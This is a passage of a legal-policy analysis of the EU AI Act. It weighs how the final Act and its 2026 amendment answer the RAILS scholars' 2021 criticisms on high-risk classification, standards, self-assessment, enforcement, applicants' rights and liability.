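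The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful", because that involves judging them. A benefits office chatbot can qualify if it supplies a claimant's age, but not if it answers legal questions about the claimant's case. The Commission's draft is less convincing on summaries. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information. But summarising also involves judging which information is useful, and an official under time pressure may not notice what was left out.

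With the exemption, legislators partly met the call for finer classes. Classification now depends on what a system contributes to a decision, not just on the field in which someone uses it. But the exemption only lets some systems out of the high-risk class and creates no grades within it. A program that ranks job applicants and one that helps a judge interpret the law face the same list of requirements. The exemption also gives providers another question to decide for themselves, although the authors already thought providers had too much discretion.

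### Products with AI inside and systems already in use

The authors feared that an AI system in a regulated product would need one conformity assessment under product law and another once a manufacturer built it into a machine. For most such products, Article 43(3) of the draft already addressed much of this by making the AI requirements part of the product-law assessment. The remaining problem was overlapping rules and paperwork.

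Article 8(2) of the final Act lets providers include their AI tests and documents in those that product law already requires. The 2026 amendment goes further by adding Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which duties. The amendment also changed the EU's Machinery Regulation, the law closest to the authors' example.

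Legislators also reduced the overlap by narrowing the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that saves energy in a lift would normally be outside the high-risk class, but it would be included if a fault in it could make the lift fall. These changes partly address the criticism, but how much duplication disappears depends largely on what the Commission decides by August 2027.

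The authors' last objection to the high-risk rules concerned systems sold before the rules apply. The draft would have covered these systems only after "significant changes" in their design or intended purpose, whereas it set a low threshold for the "substantial modification" that triggers a fresh assessment of a new system. The authors pointed out that the test for older systems leaves out threats from outside. An old hiring program becomes more dangerous if hackers find a new way to manipulate it, even if nobody has changed the program.

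The final Article 111 keeps this approach and mentions only significant changes in design. It adds one deadline, under which providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer can keep using an old hiring program indefinitely. Postponing the high-risk rules also exempted more systems. McCann FitzGerald put the cut-off for Annex III systems at the new starting date, 2 December 2027, which gives companies 16 more months to bring systems into use under the old terms. The European Commission's draft mentions the postponement but still gives the original cut-off of 2 August 2026.

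Much will depend on what counts as a change in design. A bank that retrains its credit-scoring model every year on new data might argue that the design stays the same, and the Act does not settle whether retraining counts as a change. The deadline for public authorities partly addresses the criticism, but for private companies the gap is at least as wide as it was in 2021.

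## Who checks compliance, and what can affected people do?

Ebers and colleagues argued that the draft underregulated AI because its rules for high-risk systems had several connected weaknesses. The requirements were vague, so private standards bodies would decide what they meant, and most providers would then judge their own compliance. National authorities could intervene later, but they would have no precise rules to measure a product against. Affected people could not complain to these authorities. The draft provided for penalties and recalls, but Ebers and colleagues doubted that authorities could use them effectively under these conditions.

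### What do the requirements demand?

The draft required training, validation and testing data to be free of errors and complete. The RAILS critique called this "quite impossible to meet" and noted that it would also rule out differential privacy, a useful technique that makes data deliberately inaccurate by adding random noise, so that nobody can work out one person's details. Under the final Article 10(3), data must be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's purpose. This meets the criticism, although the Act does not expressly allow added noise.

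The RAILS scholars also complained that the proposal required providers to look for bias without defining it. The final law still doesn't define bias, but Article 10(2) limits the search to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it requires providers to take measures against them.

Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a job are qualified. A program that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects men 1.5 times as often as women. A program that picks 50 of each selects both groups at the same rate, but it turns away ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women. The final law partly meets the criticism, but Article 10 does not help a provider decide which program is biased. Whether an employer can justify such a difference is a question of equality law, which a court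 usually decides only after someone has sued.

The draft required the person overseeing an AI system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The RAILS scholars warned that this could amount to an indirect ban on opaque systems. The final Article 14 removes that danger by requiring only enough information to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

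They also wrote that the draft did not mention any duty for users to ensure oversight. This was slightly unfair, because users had to follow the provider's instructions, which had to describe the oversight measures. Article 26(2) now explicitly requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not specify when or how a person must step in, except for biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match.

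Legislators did better at removing impossible demands than vague ones, and the two aims conflict. The proposal's requirement that data be "free of errors" was clear but impossible to meet. The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible", which is achievable but lets the provider decide how much effort is enough. Similarly, Article 9 requires that the risk left after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges. Providers must also test their systems against metrics set in advance, but they choose the metrics.

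### Who writes the standards?

Harmonised standards, which are voluntary, are supposed to supply the detail missing from the Act. The RAILS scholars objected to leaving ethical questions to private bodies, mainly because there was no democratic oversight, consumer and civil society groups had too little influence, and courts could not review the standards. They wanted the Act itself to specify which forms of algorithmic discrimination it prohibits and how providers must reduce bias and explain results. Standards would then only apply these rules to particular products.

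The point about courts is overstated. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard. But neither route gives a job applicant a simple way to challenge a standard.

The final Act keeps the system the RAILS scholars criticised. Article 40 calls for a balanced representation of interests in drafting standards. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The draft already contained a similar power.

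A joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that standard-setting for AI was "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as private and "market driven". Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft the standards. The responsible Commission department had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the affiliations of the committee's experts.

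The criticism of standardisation remains unanswered. The Commission's main safeguard is its review of each finished standard before it gains legal effect. This review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is less useful where the Act gives no guidance, as on the meaning of fairness, because there is little to compare the standard with. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

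The drafting has also taken much longer than planned. A European Parliament timeline shows that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies as EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its compliance work, not how accurate or fair its product must be. The standards for data, transparency and human oversight were still in development.

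The standards bodies influenced the law's timing as well as its content. Their delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment mainly bought time and left the "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" in place. The demands do largely remain. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 barely changed, although more companies may now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It is harder to judge whether the demands are excessive while most of the standards are missing. As with the definition of AI, vague wording can burden a cautious company and let a careless one do very little, so Raposo and the RAILS scholars, who feared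 underregulation, can both be right.

The authors had also asked for reform of the standards organisations. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current law on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. It would speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Faster drafting would help with missed deadlines, but more representation for small companies would not give consumers the influence the authors wanted them to have.

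### Do most providers still check themselves?

Legislators did not accept the RAILS scholars' criticism of self-assessment. Under Article 43(2), providers in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including employment, credit and law enforcement, still carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In the remaining area, biometrics, a provider needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Outside checks on biometric systems may therefore become rarer as more standards appear.

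The final law does not meet the criticism, but Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside checks to the other seven areas. In doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The draft already contained this power, although the RAILS scholars did not mention it.

The main example in the RAILS critique does not support its case well. The critique cites 400,000 defective breast implants as proof that CE marking had failed to protect health, but it also says that TÜV Rheinland, an outside certifier (or "notified body"), had approved them. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hidden this from the inspectors. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though it had to act on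 signs of a problem.

A dishonest AI company could likewise show an assessor a clean data set and train its product on another. The assessor would also have a commercial reason not to be too strict, because providers may choose their notified body.

External checks can still catch honest mistakes, such as when a provider hasn't noticed that its hiring software marks down applicants with career breaks. The implant case therefore supports better external checks, with product tests and unannounced visits, rather than external checks as such. EU medical device law has since made unannounced audits compulsory.

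### Can public authorities fill the gap?

The RAILS scholars argued that national authorities lacked the "substantive standards" to decide whether a provider had broken the law. This goes too far, because authorities and courts often apply broad terms such as "safe" or "appropriate", and they can find a breach of Article 10 without a technical standard. The greater danger is that 27 countries will interpret the same words differently. The scholars pointed to the GDPR, where protection varies with the authorities' resources and willingness to act.

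The RAILS scholars also doubted the independence of the European AI Board, because the Commission would have chaired it and could have vetoed its rules of procedure. Under the final Article 65, a representative of a member state chairs the Board, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote. The current chair is Jean Carberry (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's reduced role meets the criticism of the Board's independence. But the Board still only advises and coordinates, so legislators did not address the complaint that it cannot enforce anything.

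The AI Office has enforcement powers. It supervises general-purpose models, and under the 2024 text it could also supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The 2026 amendment made the Office, rather than national authorities, responsible for most such systems and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This should reduce differences between countries. But the Office is part of the Commission, whose influence worried the RAILS scholars. The Commission has lost the Board's chair but gained direct power over companies. National authorities still supervise most hiring software from specialist firms.

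Ebers and colleagues wanted data protection authorities to supervise the Act, because they already enforce the GDPR where AI systems use personal data. The final Act partly follows this by requiring member states to choose data protection authorities, or bodies with comparable independence, for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts. In other areas, member states may choose different authorities. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act.

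### Where the authors wanted lighter duties

The RAILS scholars wanted less supervision on some points. They considered 15 days too short for reporting a serious incident, because faults in complex software are hard to trace. Article 73 of the final law keeps this as the general limit but shortens it to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. However, providers may send an incomplete first report and add the analysis later, which addresses much of the practical concern.

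The RAILS scholars also wanted to delete the authorities' right to full access to training, validation and testing data. Some of these data may no longer exist. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stay on many separate devices, so the provider never holds a central copy. The scholars feared that handing over source code would expose trade secrets, and proposed that authorities test the systems instead.

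Article 74 partly addresses these objections. Authorities keep full access to the data sets "where appropriate" and can use remote connections. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

These requests fit poorly with the scholars' call for stronger enforcement. An authority would lose little by giving up access to source code, because the code of a learning system reveals less about its behaviour than tests do. Losing access to the data would matter more. An authority can discover that hiring software ranks women lower by submitting invented CVs, but it may need the training data to find out why and to check whether the provider looked for bias. A longer reporting deadline would also leave other people exposed to a dangerous system for longer. The scholars' objection is sound where data no longer exist or are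 stored on other people's devices, but it justifies an exception rather than removing the right to access data.

### An example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose a recruiter at a private company rejects every applicant whom software ranks in the bottom half, and one of them suspects discrimination. The proposal gave that applicant no individual rights. The RAILS scholars considered this lack "arguably one of the most crucial points" in their critique, and the final Act differs most clearly from the proposal on this issue.

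| Question | Proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the employer disclose that it used the software? | No | Yes (Article 26(11)) |
| Can the applicant demand an explanation? | No | Yes, from the employer (Article 86) |
| Can the applicant complain to the authority? | No right to do so | Yes (Article 85) |
| Must the employer assess the effect on fundamental rights? | No | Not if it is an ordinary private company (Article 27) |
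| Does the Act itself provide compensation? | No | No |

The applicant can ask what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right adds most when a person formally makes the decision, since the GDPR already gives people some rights over fully automated decisions. But the employer might answer only that the software ranked the applicant 80th out of 100 and that the recruiter followed the ranking. The employer may know little more, because the Act requires providers to supply information that helps explain a result only "where applicable". The Act includes the duty to explain that the RAILS scholars called for, but the explanation may not reveal whether the software discriminates.

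The right to complain is also limited. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The Act does not give the applicant a right to a decision on the case or a right to sue the provider or the employer for breaking the Act's rules. The RAILS scholars had criticised the proposal for lacking both a complaint procedure and a right to sue, so the final law partly meets their criticism.

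Legislators also brought the Act under the EU law on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. This could help bank customers harmed by a faulty credit score. It probably does not help job applicants, because they are not acting as consumers.

The RAILS scholars had asked for deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact of using them. Article 27 partly meets this request by requiring an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who could suffer harm and what they will do about it, and send the results to the authority. A city council that used the same hiring software would have to do this, but the private employer does not. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR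 may already require.

The applicant could also look up the software in the public EU database. The RAILS scholars wanted it to include every AI system that public authorities use, and private systems with a significant impact on people. They also complained that the entries would omit a system's intended purpose, but Annex VIII of the draft required a description of it. The final law partly meets the demand for wider coverage. Public authorities must now register their use of most high-risk systems and may not use unregistered ones. Private deployers do not have to register, and entries on policing and migration are not public.

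These rights will do little for applicants until the postponed high-risk rules apply, and even then they will be additions to a law about products. *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, a later analysis of the final Act by Ruschemeier and Bareis, attributes the Act's shortcomings largely to the attempt to combine protecting fundamental rights with regulating product risk, while also building a competitive AI market. The 2021 paper, which Ruschemeier co-wrote, had backed the risk-based approach and mostly proposed repairs to it. The later judgement is harsher, and the applicant's position lends it some support, because a product check can establish that software meets general requirements, while discrimination depends on how an employer treated a particular person.

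### Who pays for the damage?

The RAILS scholars accepted that a product-safety law need not contain liability rules, but they wanted it to state that it does not affect claims for damages. The final Act partly meets this criticism. Recital 9 confirms that existing EU rights to compensation continue to apply, but it does not settle the scholars' main concern, which was whether a breach of the Act gives the victim a claim under national law.

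In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic program can therefore claim compensation more easily than before. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job opportunity or discrimination as such.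 The rejected applicant would still have to rely mainly on equality law and sue the employer.
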